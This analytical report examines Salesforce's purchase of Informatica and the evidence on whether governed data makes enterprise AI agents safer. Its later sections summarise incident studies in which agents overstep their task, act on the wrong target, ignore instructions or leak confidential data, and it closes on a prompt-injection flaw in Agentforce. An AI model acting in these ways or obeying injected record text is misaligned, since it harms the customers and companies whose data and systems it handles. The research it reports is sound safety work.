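# What the Salesforce–Informatica merger means for enterprise AI data governance

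## The merger and the data tools it brings together

Salesforce bought the data-management company Informatica in November 2025 for about $8 billion. Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, in which companies keep their sales, service and marketing records. It also sells Agentforce, a platform for building AI agents, which are systems that run on a language model, read company data and take actions such as issuing a refund. Informatica's products support data governance, meaning the rules, roles and tools an organisation uses to decide what its data means, who may use it and for what, and how good it must be. Salesforce now owns both the agent platform and a large set of tools for preparing the data that agents read.

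### The deal

The two companies had held earlier merger talks, which were advanced by April 2024 but collapsed because they could not agree on terms, according to Reuters' *Salesforce’s talks to buy Informatica fizzle, WSJ reports* (2024). The estimated price was $11 billion, according to the title of CRN's *Salesforce Drops $11B Informatica Acquisition Pursuit*. Fisher (2024), in *Salesforce Backs Out of Informatica Deal, Reports*, cites an unnamed Bloomberg source who said the disagreement was over price.

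Informatica's shares fell about 9%, from $38.48 on 12 April to $35.19 a week later, by CRN's figures. BARC's *Salesforce To Acquire Informatica* reports a fall of up to 59%, so most of the drop must have come after the talks ended.

Salesforce got a lower price by waiting. On 27 May 2025 Salesforce (2025) announced an agreement to buy Informatica for $25 a share in cash, 35% below the share price on 12 April 2024. The total of about $8 billion is the equity value, or the price of the shares, excluding the stake Salesforce already held. Holders of roughly 63% of the votes consented in writing, so the deal needed no further shareholder approval. The private-equity firm Permira, which had taken Informatica off the stock market in 2015 for $5.3 billion, owned nearly half the company, according to BARC.

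Salesforce and Informatica expected to close the merger early in Salesforce's fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 February 2026. They closed it on 18 November 2025.

In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Salesforce (2026) gives a higher price of $9.6 billion, nearly all of it cash. Informatica's debt probably explains much of the gap. Salesforce borrowed $6 billion for the purchase, partly to repay some of that debt, and the liabilities it took over include no loans. Salesforce also gives preliminary values of $1.84 billion for Informatica's customer relationships and $1.62 billion for its technology.

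Informatica brings in a small share of its new owner's revenue. In the quarter to 31 July 2026, it contributed $456 million of the $11.3 billion that Salesforce (2026) reported, or about 4%.

### What each company sold, and to whom

Salesforce started in 1999, renting sales and service software to customers over the internet. It grew largely by acquisition, buying MuleSoft in 2018, Tableau in 2019 and Slack, a workplace messaging service, in 2021. Informatica started in 1993 with tools that copy data out of one system, convert it and load it into another, and later expanded into most branches of data management. Its main platform is the Intelligent Data Management Cloud (IDMC). Aslett points out in *Salesforce Intention for Informatica Will Bolster AI and Data Efforts* that in 2025 a substantial share of Informatica's revenue still came from software on customers' own machines. Aslett is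 a research director at ISG, which sells marketing services to software vendors and advice to software buyers.

The two companies' customer bases differ in number and size. BARC, an analyst firm that helps companies choose software, counts about 150,000 Salesforce customers, many of them small or medium-sized, and about 5,000 Informatica customers, most of them large. More than 80 of the Fortune 100 were Informatica customers when the deal was announced.

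BARC explains that Salesforce acquired the means to understand, integrate and govern data. The data in Informatica's systems belongs to Informatica's customers. Some early commentary therefore misdescribed the purchase. For example, an analyst at the brokerage Wedbush Securities called Informatica "a gold mine of data" in *Salesforce just dropped $8 billion on Informatica* (McKenna, 2025).

### The five tools in one refund

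An invented case shows what those tools do. Anna Keller returns a coffee machine to an online shop and asks for her $180 back. Her old bank card has expired, so the shop will post a cheque, and an AI agent handles the request. Keller appears three times in the shop's two systems:

| Record | System | Name | Address | Marketing e-mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CRM | Anna Keller | 14 Mill Lane | Yes |
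| 2 | CRM | A. Keller | 9 Harbour Street | Consent withdrawn |
| 3 | Billing | Anna Keler | 14 Mill Lane | (empty) |

She moved to Harbour Street in April. Her order for the coffee machine is attached to record 3.

The agent first needs a data catalog to find the right data. A catalog is a searchable inventory of an organisation's data that records what the data means, who owns it and how sensitive it is. It holds only this metadata, or data about data, and leaves the customer records where they are. The shop's catalog would show that orders are in the billing system, that the finance team owns them, and that "address" in that system means the address on the day of purchase. Without the catalog, an agent might search only the CRM, find no order and refuse a refund that the shop owes. In SiliconANGLE's *Informatica expands agentic AI strategy with headless data services* (2026), Informatica's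 head of metadata products, Gaurav Pathak, compares metadata to the table of contents of an encyclopedia. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent needs a guide to which data is relevant.

Once the agent has found the records, it needs to check whether they are reliable. Data quality covers how accurate, complete, current and consistent data is, and the checks that measure and repair it. Here a check would flag the misspelt surname and the empty consent field in record 3, which a poorly written program might read as permission. No format check will catch that Keller has moved out of the Mill Lane address, because the street exists and the postcode matches.

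Writing such checks has been slow. Pathak told SiliconANGLE that organisations used to write at most four or five rules a week, and that some reached 200 a day with Informatica's Data Quality Agent, which turns plain-language requests into working rules. The 200-a-day figure is the vendor's, based on preview customers, and doesn't measure how many of the rules are right.

Two of the three records give Mill Lane, so an agent that went by majority would post the cheque there. Data lineage, the record of where data came from, what changed it and where it went, guards against this. Here it would show that the two records agree only because a nightly program copied the address from record 3 to record 1, whereas Keller typed the Harbour Street address herself. If the cheque still goes to the wrong address, staff can use the same record to find the fault. Informatica's summer 2025 release added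 automatic mapping of data flows all the way to AI models, which matters when staff need to know what an agent had read before it acted.

Somebody still has to establish that these three entries are one woman. Master data management (MDM) matches duplicates and merges them into one agreed record for each customer, product or supplier, which RTTNews calls a "golden record". Typically the software scores the similarity of names, phone numbers and e-mail addresses and joins records that score above a threshold. It then applies rules about which value to keep, such as the latest address the customer confirmed. Without MDM, the agent could look for an earlier refund under record 2, find none, and pay again for a return that a colleague had already settled under record 3. If the threshold is too low, however, the software might merge Anna Keller with a sister who once lived at Mill Lane, and every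 system that reads the golden record would then use the wrong data.

Privacy tools find personal data, label it and enforce the limits that the law or the customer has set on its use. Keller's withdrawn consent rules out the discount offer that the agent might otherwise add to the confirmation, but the shop still owes her the refund. The withdrawal appears only on record 2, so a privacy rule protects her fully only after MDM has joined the three records. In May 2025, before the merger, Informatica was a Salesforce partner and already planned to supply Agentforce with customer records that included contact details, contact preferences and consent status under European and Californian privacy law.

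### Data governance, access control and AI governance

Better data does little to prevent some of an agent's mistakes. Even if all five tools work and the agent has one correct record for Keller, it could still refund $1,800 instead of $180, or read out her bank details to someone who claims to be her.

Access control determines who may read which data and take which actions. For example, Agent Identity, which Salesforce announced on 3 December 2026, lets users give an agent narrower rights than their own (Dotson, 2026, *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory*). The agent might be allowed to read account details and draft an e-mail, but not to send it until a person has reviewed it. Informatica also sells an access control module, Cloud Data Access Management, which sets policies on which rows of a table a person may see. In May 2026, Informatica (2026)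 announced that these policies now carry over automatically to tables in Snowflake, a cloud data platform. For the shop, access control determines whether the agent may pay $180 without a manager's approval, but it doesn't help in choosing between Mill Lane and Harbour Street.

AI governance sets rules for the models and agents themselves: which model the shop uses, who tests and approves it, what it must log, when a human takes over, and who is responsible for its errors. Under these rules, the shop might test its refund agent on duplicate customer records before using it with real customers.

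Product descriptions often blur the distinction between data governance, access control and control over agents' behaviour. For example, Salesforce writes in its annual report that Data 360, its product for unifying customer data, is designed to make every data point "permissioned, governed, and compliant", and that agents act only within approved boundaries. The distinction matters for judging the merger because Informatica's main strength is in the data.

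### Where the products fit

| Product | What it does | Its part in the refund |
|---|---|---|
| IDMC | Catalogs, checks, traces, merges and moves data across a company's systems | Builds one record for Keller from CRM and billing data |
| Data 360 (Data Cloud until 2025) | Unifies customer data for Salesforce's applications and agents | Supplies Keller's profile to the agent |
| Agentforce | Builds and runs AI agents | Runs the agent that checks the claim |
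| MuleSoft | Connects applications so that one can call another | Passes the payment instruction to the billing system |
| Tableau | Analyses and charts data | Shows managers how refunds are developing |

The products overlap more than the table shows. IDMC and MuleSoft both move data between systems, an overlap that Aslett noted when the companies announced the deal. Like IDMC, Data 360 cleans and unifies records. It can also query data in outside systems without copying it. Data 360 and IDMC differ mainly in scope. Data 360 centres on customer data, whereas IDMC also handles product, supplier and financial data and connects to old systems on a company's own premises.

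Integrating the products has taken time. In May 2026, six months after closing, Salesforce released a connector that moves data in both directions between Data 360 and other enterprise systems while keeping its lineage (Salesforce, 2026). The shop in the example would have most needed the integration of Informatica's MDM with Data 360, which Salesforce scheduled for the third quarter of 2026. A Data Steward Agent to resolve quality problems and match records was due in the fourth.

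MuleSoft now brings together data governance and AI governance. Its Agent Fabric keeps a register of a company's agents, including those that run on other vendors' platforms. Since spring 2026, a catalog in Agent Fabric has listed agents alongside Informatica's data assets.

The refund agent does not have to run on Agentforce either. In May 2026 Informatica opened IDMC's functions to outside agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications use to call outside tools and data services. Salesforce has similarly opened its own platform. In August Salesforce (2026) introduced a plugin that lets Anthropic's Claude work with Salesforce data and workflows, and on 2 December Salesforce (2026) announced one for ChatGPT, which connects through an MCP server and preserves a company's existing permissions and approvals.

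When Salesforce (2025) announced that the merger had closed, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, argued that a company must put its data in order before its AI can work well. Salesforce already had metadata on the objects and fields in its own software, and Informatica was to add context and lineage from every other system a customer runs. Informatica's chief executive, Amit Walia, promised customers "a single vendor" for applications, trusted data and AI agents, while also calling Informatica the "Switzerland" of data management.

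## Analysts' case for joining data governance to an agent platform

Benioff and Walia had an interest in praising the merger, but several analyst firms made much the same argument in 2025. They argued that Salesforce lacked data governance tools, that Informatica has them, and that a single owner can connect them to AI agents better than a customer can connect separate products. The analysts had good grounds for saying that Salesforce had a gap and that Informatica could fill much of it. They offered less support for the claim about a single owner, which the case for a merger depends on because customers could already buy from both companies.

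### The gap in Salesforce's tools

According to HFS Research's *Salesforce's $8b Informatica bet*, Data Cloud (now Data 360) had struggled to live up to its promises because of integration gaps and "a limited governance layer". HFS sells large companies research and access to its analysts.

*Salesforce Fills Its Data Governance Gap*, by the market-research firm TBR, traces Salesforce's data governance problem to its acquisitions and to AppExchange, its marketplace for other companies' applications. The acquired products and outside applications store data in different formats, but an agent that works across them needs consistent formats.

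Competitors had also argued that Salesforce's agents lacked direct access to a company's core data, Kirkpatrick and Shimmin (2025) report in *Salesforce Signs Agreement to Acquire Data Management Vendor Informatica for $8 Billion*. Much of that data sits in enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, which handle finance, stock and orders. Some of these critics sell ERP systems. Kirkpatrick and Shimmin work for Futurum, which discloses current or past research and advisory work with companies named in the article.

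According to Forrester's *Salesforce Accelerates Its Path To Agentic AI*, Agentforce had also sold more slowly than expected, and a stronger data foundation was critical to its growth. Forrester, too, sells advice to companies. Later sales figures don't fit its assessment well. TBR put Agentforce's annual recurring revenue at $100 million in early 2025, and Verdict reports that it was $800 million in the quarter that ended in January 2026. Salesforce owned Informatica for only the last eleven weeks of that period, so most of the growth came without it. However, sales figures don't measure how well the agents work.

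Salesforce had also announced its own enterprise-wide metadata layer and governance features in October 2025, a month before the merger closed. Aslett described a narrower gap than HFS did, saying that Data Cloud could already unify data for Salesforce's applications and that Informatica would add depth and better access to data held elsewhere.

### What Informatica adds

TBR argues that Informatica's data pipelines suit companies with some systems in the cloud and others on their own premises, and that Salesforce would otherwise have had to build or buy such pipelines. It also expects Informatica's metadata to help in regulated industries, where a company may have to explain what an agent did. Kirkpatrick and Shimmin likewise expect lineage to help with audits.

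In *Salesforce Acquires Informatica to Create a New Platform for Agentic AI*, Ikonnikov, of the IT advisory firm Info-Tech, puts more weight on Informatica's knowledge graph, a network of linked metadata. Ikonnikov argues that the graph gives agents common definitions of terms such as "customer". ServiceNow, which also sells AI agents, had just bought data.world, a company with a similar tool. At least two platform vendors therefore saw the same need, though that isn't evidence that the tools work.

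BARC was more sceptical. It compared the deal to buying a whole supermarket for one aisle, customer data. Whether Salesforce can use the other data, such as finance and supply-chain data, depends on what customers ask their agents to do. The refund agent in the coffee-machine case needs mostly customer data. In September 2026, however, Salesforce gave the example of an agent that must answer "Can we fulfill this order today?" That agent would need customer relationship data from the CRM, stock figures from the ERP system and the customer's entitlements from the contracts.

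BARC also found Informatica inexperienced in three areas that matter for agents:

- **Unstructured data**, such as e-mails, contracts and recordings.
- **Vector and graph technology**, which lets software search by meaning or follow links between items.
- **Model governance**, the control of AI models themselves.

Other analysts disagreed. Forrester placed Informatica at the forefront of AI governance and credited it with handling both structured and unstructured data, and Ikonnikov praised its graph. The disagreement over graphs may be partly about terminology, since a graph of metadata is different from a database that stores a company's own records as a graph.

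On the other two areas, the way Salesforce later divided these roles among its products supports BARC's view. Salesforce now markets Informatica, Data 360, MuleSoft and Tableau together as a "Trusted Context" solution, meaning data combined with its definitions, history and relationships. It assigns unstructured data to Data 360 and agent governance to MuleSoft.

Unstructured data is also becoming more important. On 3 December 2026 Salesforce announced Agent Memory, which stores what agents learn from interactions with customers and employees. In Dotson's example, a customer tells a sales agent about plans to expand into Europe, and a marketing agent could later use that information.

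### Why one owner might connect them better

Forrester's Noel Yuhanna told VentureBeat that data and AI are "two sides of the same coin" and that vendors must integrate them tightly. Forrester concluded that Informatica would make Salesforce's combined platform "fully agent-ready". Even BARC thought customers of both companies would have fewer suppliers to manage and might pay less in total.

The analysts said little about how common ownership would achieve this, but the example of the shop that owes Anna Keller a refund suggests one way. If the shop buys MDM from one company and its agent platform from another, its own staff may have to connect the golden record to the profile the agent reads, then repair the connection whenever either supplier changes its product. If the cheque goes to the wrong address, each supplier can blame the other. A single owner can build the connection once for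 all its customers and is responsible for both ends.

However, separate companies can do much of this through a partnership. Before the merger, Informatica had planned to supply Agentforce with customer records. It also offers an extension that automatically publishes golden records to Databricks, an independent data platform. Salesforce listed that extension as available when the matching integration with its own Data 360 was probably still unfinished. Common ownership may eventually produce a deeper connection, but the analysts didn't compare customers who had tried both arrangements.

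HFS expected integration to bring customers new licences, more training and greater dependence on Salesforce's plans, and it advised them, "Don't assume seamless functionality." Aslett doubted that Salesforce could easily sell each company's products to the other's customers. He thought most of those customers had already invested heavily in both enterprise software and data management, so most sales would require a complex migration from a rival product. He expected Informatica to operate independently for a considerable time.

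BARC's Kevin Petrie told VentureBeat that Informatica needs enough autonomy to keep developing its broad range of tools for existing customers. That is hard to reconcile with the case for a single owner, which depends on close integration. Engineers who are connecting customer records to Agentforce have less time to improve the tools that a manufacturer uses for its supplier records.

### The overlap with MuleSoft

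Salesforce already owned MuleSoft, which also connects systems, and analysts noticed the overlap at once. Aragon Research's *The $8 Billion Bet* mentions it in the subtitle. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, explains that Informatica handles large batches, such as cleaning and moving huge volumes of records in the background, while MuleSoft connects systems in real time. But both can often do the same job, so customers may struggle to choose between two expensive tools, or end up with conflicting governance rules in the two.

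Analysts and competitors offered different forecasts:

- HFS thought Salesforce could spin off MuleSoft to help pay for Informatica or to satisfy competition regulators.
- Ikonnikov expected Salesforce either to merge the two or to move MuleSoft away from its agent platform, because MuleSoft had little data governance of its own.
- Gaurav Dhillon predicted "massive turmoil" for customers as Salesforce squeezed two old platforms into one, in ITPro's *‘A bold and highly strategic move’*. Dhillon co-founded Informatica but now runs SnapLogic, a competitor to both products.

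None of this had happened by December 2026, and Salesforce still owned MuleSoft. SiliconANGLE's *Salesforce defines Informatica’s role in unified data strategy* (2025) reports that Salesforce explained its thinking on the apparent overlap three weeks after the deal closed. According to ChannelDrive's version of Salesforce's text, *Salesforce, Informatica Deliver Trusted Enterprise Context for AI Accuracy*, Informatica adds metadata, lineage, governance and data quality to Data 360, while MuleSoft supplies live signals from other systems and triggers actions in them.

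Ikonnikov was right that MuleSoft needed a new role, but Salesforce moved it closer to the agents. In October 2026 Salesforce expanded MuleSoft's Agent Fabric to stop agents that fail or run up excessive costs. The division between MuleSoft and Informatica is clearer than in 2025, though a customer who only wants to move data between two systems may still have to choose between them.

### Salesforce's record with earlier acquisitions

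VentureBeat reported that Salesforce's acquisitions of MuleSoft, Tableau and Slack had all worked out well and that all three had grown. TBR called MuleSoft and Tableau "healthy growth drivers". Kirkpatrick and Shimmin thought Salesforce had handled Tableau well, but expected Informatica to be much harder because it has long worked with many competing platforms.

BARC treated Tableau as a warning. It reported that customers who used Tableau without other Salesforce products had faced pricing problems and seen the product get less attention, and that many executives had left. It also said the integration of Slack and MuleSoft had fallen short and left users with "fragmented experiences".

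These judgements can all be true, because VentureBeat and TBR looked mainly at growth, while BARC looked at what customers experienced. Salesforce's large sales force can sell more of an acquired product even as the product gets worse for people who use nothing else from Salesforce. BARC's concern is therefore more relevant to most existing Informatica customers, although BARC gave no figures on how common the problems were.

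### What Salesforce had released by December 2026

Vendors often announce a product long before customers can use it. The table shows the status Salesforce gave for the main products in May 2026, except for the last row, which is from September. CLAIRE is Informatica's AI engine.

| Product | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Data 360 Connector and Scanner | Moves data between Data 360 and other systems | Generally available, spring 2026 |
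| Agent Fabric Context Catalog | Lists agents and data assets together | Generally available, spring 2026 |
| Data Quality Agent | Turns plain-language requests into quality rules | Generally available, spring 2026 |
| MDM integration with Data 360 | Gives agents agreed records on accounts, products and suppliers | Planned for the third quarter of 2026 |
| CLAIRE in Slack | Lets staff find and check data from Slack | In preview, release planned for the fourth quarter |
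| Agentic Integration | Brings structured and unstructured data to agents in real time | Planned for the fourth quarter |
| Data Steward Agent | Resolves quality problems and matches records | Planned for the fourth quarter |
| AI Control Plane | Registers, monitors and limits agents from any vendor | Rollout planned from early fiscal 2028, which starts in February 2027 |

Salesforce delivered some of the basic connections quickly. Techstrong IT reported that Salesforce had promised its own, MuleSoft's and Informatica's catalogs would start sharing information in the first quarter of 2026. The connector and the Context Catalog, both available by spring, fulfill at least part of that promise.

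It is unclear whether "headless" data management, an important feature that lets outside agents call Informatica's tools directly, is generally available. Salesforce listed it as such in May, but its Trusted Context product page described headless IDMC as in private preview, with general release planned for the summer. A buyer should ask which functions are already generally available.

The AI Control Plane is more a tool for AI governance than for data governance. It is meant to give a company one place to see which agents it runs, what they may do, how well they perform and what they cost. Salesforce announced it as part of a larger design called the Trusted Enterprise AI Harness, which draws on Informatica, Data 360, MuleSoft and other products. The harness would supply the customer's contract, the stock level and the company's definition of "available" to the agent deciding whether an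 order can ship. Many of the underlying products exist, but as of September Salesforce had not announced prices or detailed upgrade paths.

Salesforce launched a catalog in November 2026 to ground agents in "org metadata", according to Martech Notes' *Salesforce Launches Catalog To Ground Agents In Org Metadata* (2026). An "org" is a customer's own installation of Salesforce, so the catalog appears to strengthen Salesforce's already strong knowledge of its own software.

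BARC expected the first useful results of integration within about a year and complete integration much later, and that forecast has held up well so far. Aslett was partly right about independence. Informatica still has its own name, platform and annual conference, but Salesforce released joint products within about six months after the merger closed.

There is much less evidence of results at customers. On the Trusted Context page, an executive at Wyndham Hotels & Resorts credits the combined products with helping the company move faster and automate manual work. A Yamaha architect describes them as "positioning us to safely scale" AI. In the May announcement, a manager at Rabobank says Informatica is helping the bank prepare for the future. Salesforce selected these statements, and none includes a measurement. A useful test would compare how often agents make data errors, such as paying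 the same refund twice, before and after a customer connects the products. It would also include customers who connected Informatica to another company's agents.

### Informatica's contribution to revenue

Informatica added $399 million to Salesforce's revenue in the quarter to 31 January 2026, according to Verdict. The merger closed during that quarter, so this was also Informatica's whole contribution to fiscal 2026 revenue. In its annual report, Salesforce cited a "strong start with Informatica" when it raised its revenue target for fiscal 2030 to $63 billion.

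Informatica contributed $470 million of Salesforce's $11.6 billion revenue in the quarter to 31 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Its contribution grew 3% from the previous quarter and was still about 4% of the total.

Informatica matters more to Salesforce's growth. Revenue rose 13% from a year earlier, when Salesforce didn't yet own Informatica. Without Informatica's $470 million, it would have risen by about 8%. This boost is about to fade, because next quarter's revenue will be compared with a period that already includes most of a quarter of Informatica's sales. Salesforce forecasts growth of 8 to 10% for next quarter.

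A similar effect inflates the figures for Salesforce's AI and data products. Verdict reports that annual recurring revenue from Agentforce and Data 360 more than doubled to over $2.9 billion by January 2026, but $1.1 billion of that came from Informatica's cloud business.

There is little sign yet of the cross-selling that Aslett doubted. Informatica brought in about $5.3 million a day in its first 75 days under Salesforce and $5.1 million a day in the latest quarter. These figures don't show a surge, but the lower recent rate doesn't show a decline either, because the earlier period included the end of the calendar year, when software companies often sign many contracts.

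Salesforce may profit from the merger even if the products don't work better together. When the deal closed, Informatica announced that Salesforce expected the deal to raise adjusted profit margins and earnings per share within 12 months, a year sooner than first planned. Cost cuts alone could achieve that, so meeting the target wouldn't show that combining the products helped. Revenue from joint sales would be better evidence, but it may become harder to track. Salesforce now divides its revenue into two broad categories, "Agentforce Apps" and "Data 360, Platform & Other", and outsiders can follow Informatica's sales only as long as Salesforce keeps reporting them separately.

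## Whether governed data makes AI agents safer

In Informatica's *New Global CDO Report Reveals Data Governance and AI Literacy* (2026), the company's chief product officer, Krish Vitaldevara, argues that AI brings immense risks to a company without confidence in "a reliable data foundation". For agents, that argument rests on four premises:

1. Many harmful agent errors come from wrong, stale, duplicate or unlabelled data.
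2. Governance tools find and repair such data.
3. The rules take effect when the agent reads data or acts on it, and don't just sit in a catalog.
4. Other causes of harm don't swamp the gain.

Experiments show that agents handle bad data poorly and that clear definitions help them answer questions. But few studies measure what share of agents' harmful errors comes from bad data, and the benefit of governance tools depends on that share.

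### Why the share of data errors matters

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 cases and makes 400 harmful errors, and governance tools prevent 80% of the errors that come from bad data. The table compares two companies, using invented figures.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 10,000 cases | 400 | 400 |
| Errors from bad data | 250 | 50 |
| Errors the tools prevent | 200 | 40 |
| Errors left | 200 | 360 |

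The same tools halve A's errors but cut B's by only a tenth. Even perfect tools would leave B with 350.

The gain shrinks further if the agent doesn't always use the repaired data. If A's agent reads the repaired record in only half the cases, the tools prevent about 100 errors instead of 200. The calculation also counts all errors equally, although deleting a database does far more damage than posting a cheque to an old address.

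### How often bad data is the cause

Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, tested how agents cope with faulty tools and data. They ran five agent set-ups on 120 tasks and altered one tool response in each. The agents responded properly 92% of the time on average when a tool failed, refused access or changed its format, and they did equally well against attacks. But they responded properly only 48% of the time when the tool returned stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data.

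In one task, a user asked for India's current population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion along with its year. Three of the five set-ups still presented that figure as current. The other two gave the 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion.

Safeguards around the agent did little to help with stale data. On the weakest agent, automatic retries raised the pass rate after timeouts from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10. With stale data, the pass rate stayed at 3 or 4 in 10 with every safeguard tested. This is a good argument for repairing data at its source.

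However, Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data tasks themselves, used older models such as GPT-4.1 mini, and advise treating the result as a hypothesis. Their test also measures how agents handle bad data, but not how often they encounter it. If agents fail in about half of such cases, Company A's agent would have to encounter bad data in roughly 480 of its 10,000 cases to make 250 errors, and Company B's in about 95 to make 50. A company could estimate how often its own agent encounters bad data by checking a sample of the records the agent reads.

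Public incidents mostly point to other causes. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, sorted 199 agent incidents by root cause. In the 72 that did real-world harm, the main causes were:

- acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong database or recipient (23 incidents)
- taking a high-impact action without a check (21)
- going beyond the task (10)
- ignoring an explicit instruction (7).

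None of the nine causes in the classification scheme is bad company data. Some data errors may be classified under other causes, since an agent that deletes the wrong database may have relied on a wrong label. News reports also favour dramatic failures and rarely cover ones like a misdirected refund. Coding agents account for 67 of the 199 incidents and customer-facing agents for only 5.

Collections of agent incidents can't give failure rates either. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) gathered 487 records, 92 of which describe failures without an attacker. They warn that the records don't show how many agents ran without trouble.

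Tests on customer records are closer to Salesforce's business. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 4,280 queries in two Salesforce installations filled with synthetic records. The researchers, who work for Salesforce, had removed duplicates and checked that the records were plausible. Even so, the best agent completed only about 58% of tasks that came as a single request and 35% of those that required a conversation. In 9 of 20 failed conversations the researchers examined, the agent hadn't obtained all the information it needed.

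Those scores are now out of date, as are those in *SCUBA* (2025), where agents worked through Salesforce's ordinary screens and completed at most 39% of tasks, or 50% after seeing demonstrations. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, October 2026), also from Salesforce, tested 16 newer systems on 555 tasks. A system passed a task only if it met every requirement, including taking the right actions and producing the right final records. Overall success rates ranged from 64% to 84%, but the average in customer support, the hardest area, was 56%. For all 16 systems, the most common failure was a wrong or missing action.

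Bad data can hardly explain these failures, because the researchers had confirmed that each task could be solved with the records supplied. The best system's 16% failure rate shows that agents often fail on good data, but it doesn't predict errors at real companies, because benchmark designers choose difficult tasks. Neither team set out to compare clean records with duplicate or stale ones. Salesforce could run that comparison with the test systems it already has.

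*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) reports a similar mix of causes in 900 records of agents at work. In one of four recurring failure patterns, distracting data misled the agents. In the other three, agents acted before checking, replaced a missing item with a plausible one, or made technical mistakes during the task.

### Whether the tools repair the data

*Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (2026) points out that data quality tools usually rely on rules, so they miss errors that no rule covers. The paper proposes a system that uses a language model to extend the rules whenever a missed error is found, though the first error of each kind may still do harm.

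Matching duplicates works better, at least for products. Shrestha (2026), in *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?*, compared simple rules with a language model on 2,194 pairs of product listings. The rules scored 0.950 and the language model 0.948 on F1, which combines the share of true matches a method finds with the share of its matches that are right. A perfect score is 1. If both kinds of mistake are equally common, 0.95 means the method misses one in twenty true matches and one in twenty of its matches is wrong.

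Wrong labels were harder to find. On 500 listings with brand errors that Shrestha had inserted, the language model scored 0.833 and a simple rule scored 0.721. The 80% repair rate in the invented example is therefore too high for some types of error and too low for others. It is probably most inflated for values that were once correct, such as Anna Keller's old address.

### Business definitions and correct answers

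The strongest experimental evidence for governance concerns definitions of data, which a catalog or knowledge graph can hold. Three experiments tested whether such definitions help language models answer questions about company databases:

- Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023), in *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*, asked GPT-4 about an insurance database. The model queried either the raw tables or a knowledge graph that linked them to business terms.
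- Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, used the same insurance data with newer models and a semantic layer, a set of fixed business definitions from which software builds the query.
- Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, gave three models a short document explaining a retailer's data.

| Experiment | Questions | Correct without definitions | Correct with definitions |
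|---|---|---|---|
| Sequeda and colleagues | 43 | 16.7% | 54.2% |
| Ganz and Perigaud | 11, each asked 20 times | 84.1–90.0% | 98.2–100% |
| Rumiantsau and Fokeev | 99 | 45.5–50.5% | 67.7–68.7% |

The retail test shows why definitions matter. The database held a stock count for every day, and models without the document often added the daily counts together, which gave totals about a thousand times too high. The document included an instruction to use the latest count.

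All the researchers worked for data.world, dbt Labs or Cube, which sell this kind of tool. The advantage may also shrink as models improve. On the original insurance tables, dbt Labs' semantic layer beat direct queries by 28 percentage points in 2023 but by only 8 in 2026. After dbt Labs reorganised the tables, which helped both methods, the lead was between 8 and 16 points.

Customers may not need to write the definitions by hand either. *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, September 2026), also from a vendor, reported 220 correct answers out of 220 on dbt's questions without hand-modelling.

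More metadata isn't always better. In *MCI-SQL* (2026), adding details such as table sizes and counts of empty values made queries less accurate. Format also matters. *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata* (2026) reports that accuracy ranged from 10% to 100% depending only on how the researchers presented the definitions to the model.

Another risk is tailoring definitions to the test. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) reports 94% accuracy on 547 tasks using company databases but names this risk as the main remaining challenge.

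All these experiments measure whether answers are correct, which is only indirectly related to safety. A manager may notice that a stock figure is a thousand times too high, but an agent may act on it and promise customers goods that don't exist.

### Whether the rules apply when the agent acts

The model can ignore the guidance in Cube's document. In dbt's semantic layer, software builds the query from definitions, so a question those definitions don't cover produces an error instead of a plausible wrong number. *GROUND* (2026) also enforces definitions on each query. But detecting an undefined term, or asking the user what it means, still depends on the model.

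Warnings can also reduce harm if they reach the agent in time. Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents offline. After each tool output, they added a warning that named the danger and its consequence, for example that running the tests would delete the live database. The rate of harm fell for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that didn't mention the danger, the rate stayed between 83% and 98%.

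A data catalog could help supply such warnings because it can record which database is live. But a bare label might not be enough. In the same experiment, most of the harm remained when the note stated only the fact and not its consequence. The models did no harm when a user had to confirm actions or when software tracked where data was going.

### Four cases

The argument is strongest for a duplicate record like Keller's, because merging the entries removes the cause of a second refund. Even here, it would be useful to have a payment system that allows only one refund per order, which would stop the second payment if the matching software missed the duplicate.

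An accurate salary table can still cause harm if an AI agent shows it to the wrong person. *CI-Work* (2026) describes this kind of disclosure as an agent passing on sensitive entries along with the ones a task requires. Governance tools can label the table as sensitive, but something must then enforce the label.

Relying on the model to protect confidential data worked badly in 2025. Huang and colleagues asked agents for other customers' details and confidential company information. Under standard instructions, no model refused more than 3% of the time. Explicit instructions to protect this data raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate from 0.4% to 24% on single requests, but its success on ordinary customer-facing tasks fell from 39% to 33%.

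Newer systems follow prohibitions better, though the tests aren't directly comparable. In the 2026 benchmark by Banerjee and colleagues, systems avoided everything forbidden in 91% of trials on restricted tasks, but completed the whole task correctly in only 67%.

Access control makes AI agents safer because it can keep an agent from reading a salary table when the person it is working for doesn't have permission to see it. These controls have to cover more than the agent's final answer. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) warns that data can leak at any step, including through an agent's memory or a call to another tool.

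A record can pass every quality check and still contain hostile instructions. An agent may treat that text as a command when it should only read it, which is called prompt injection. In 2025 the security company Noma found a prompt injection flaw, known as ForcedLeak, in Agentforce. The flaw could have let attackers steal CRM data and had a severity score of 9.4, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*.

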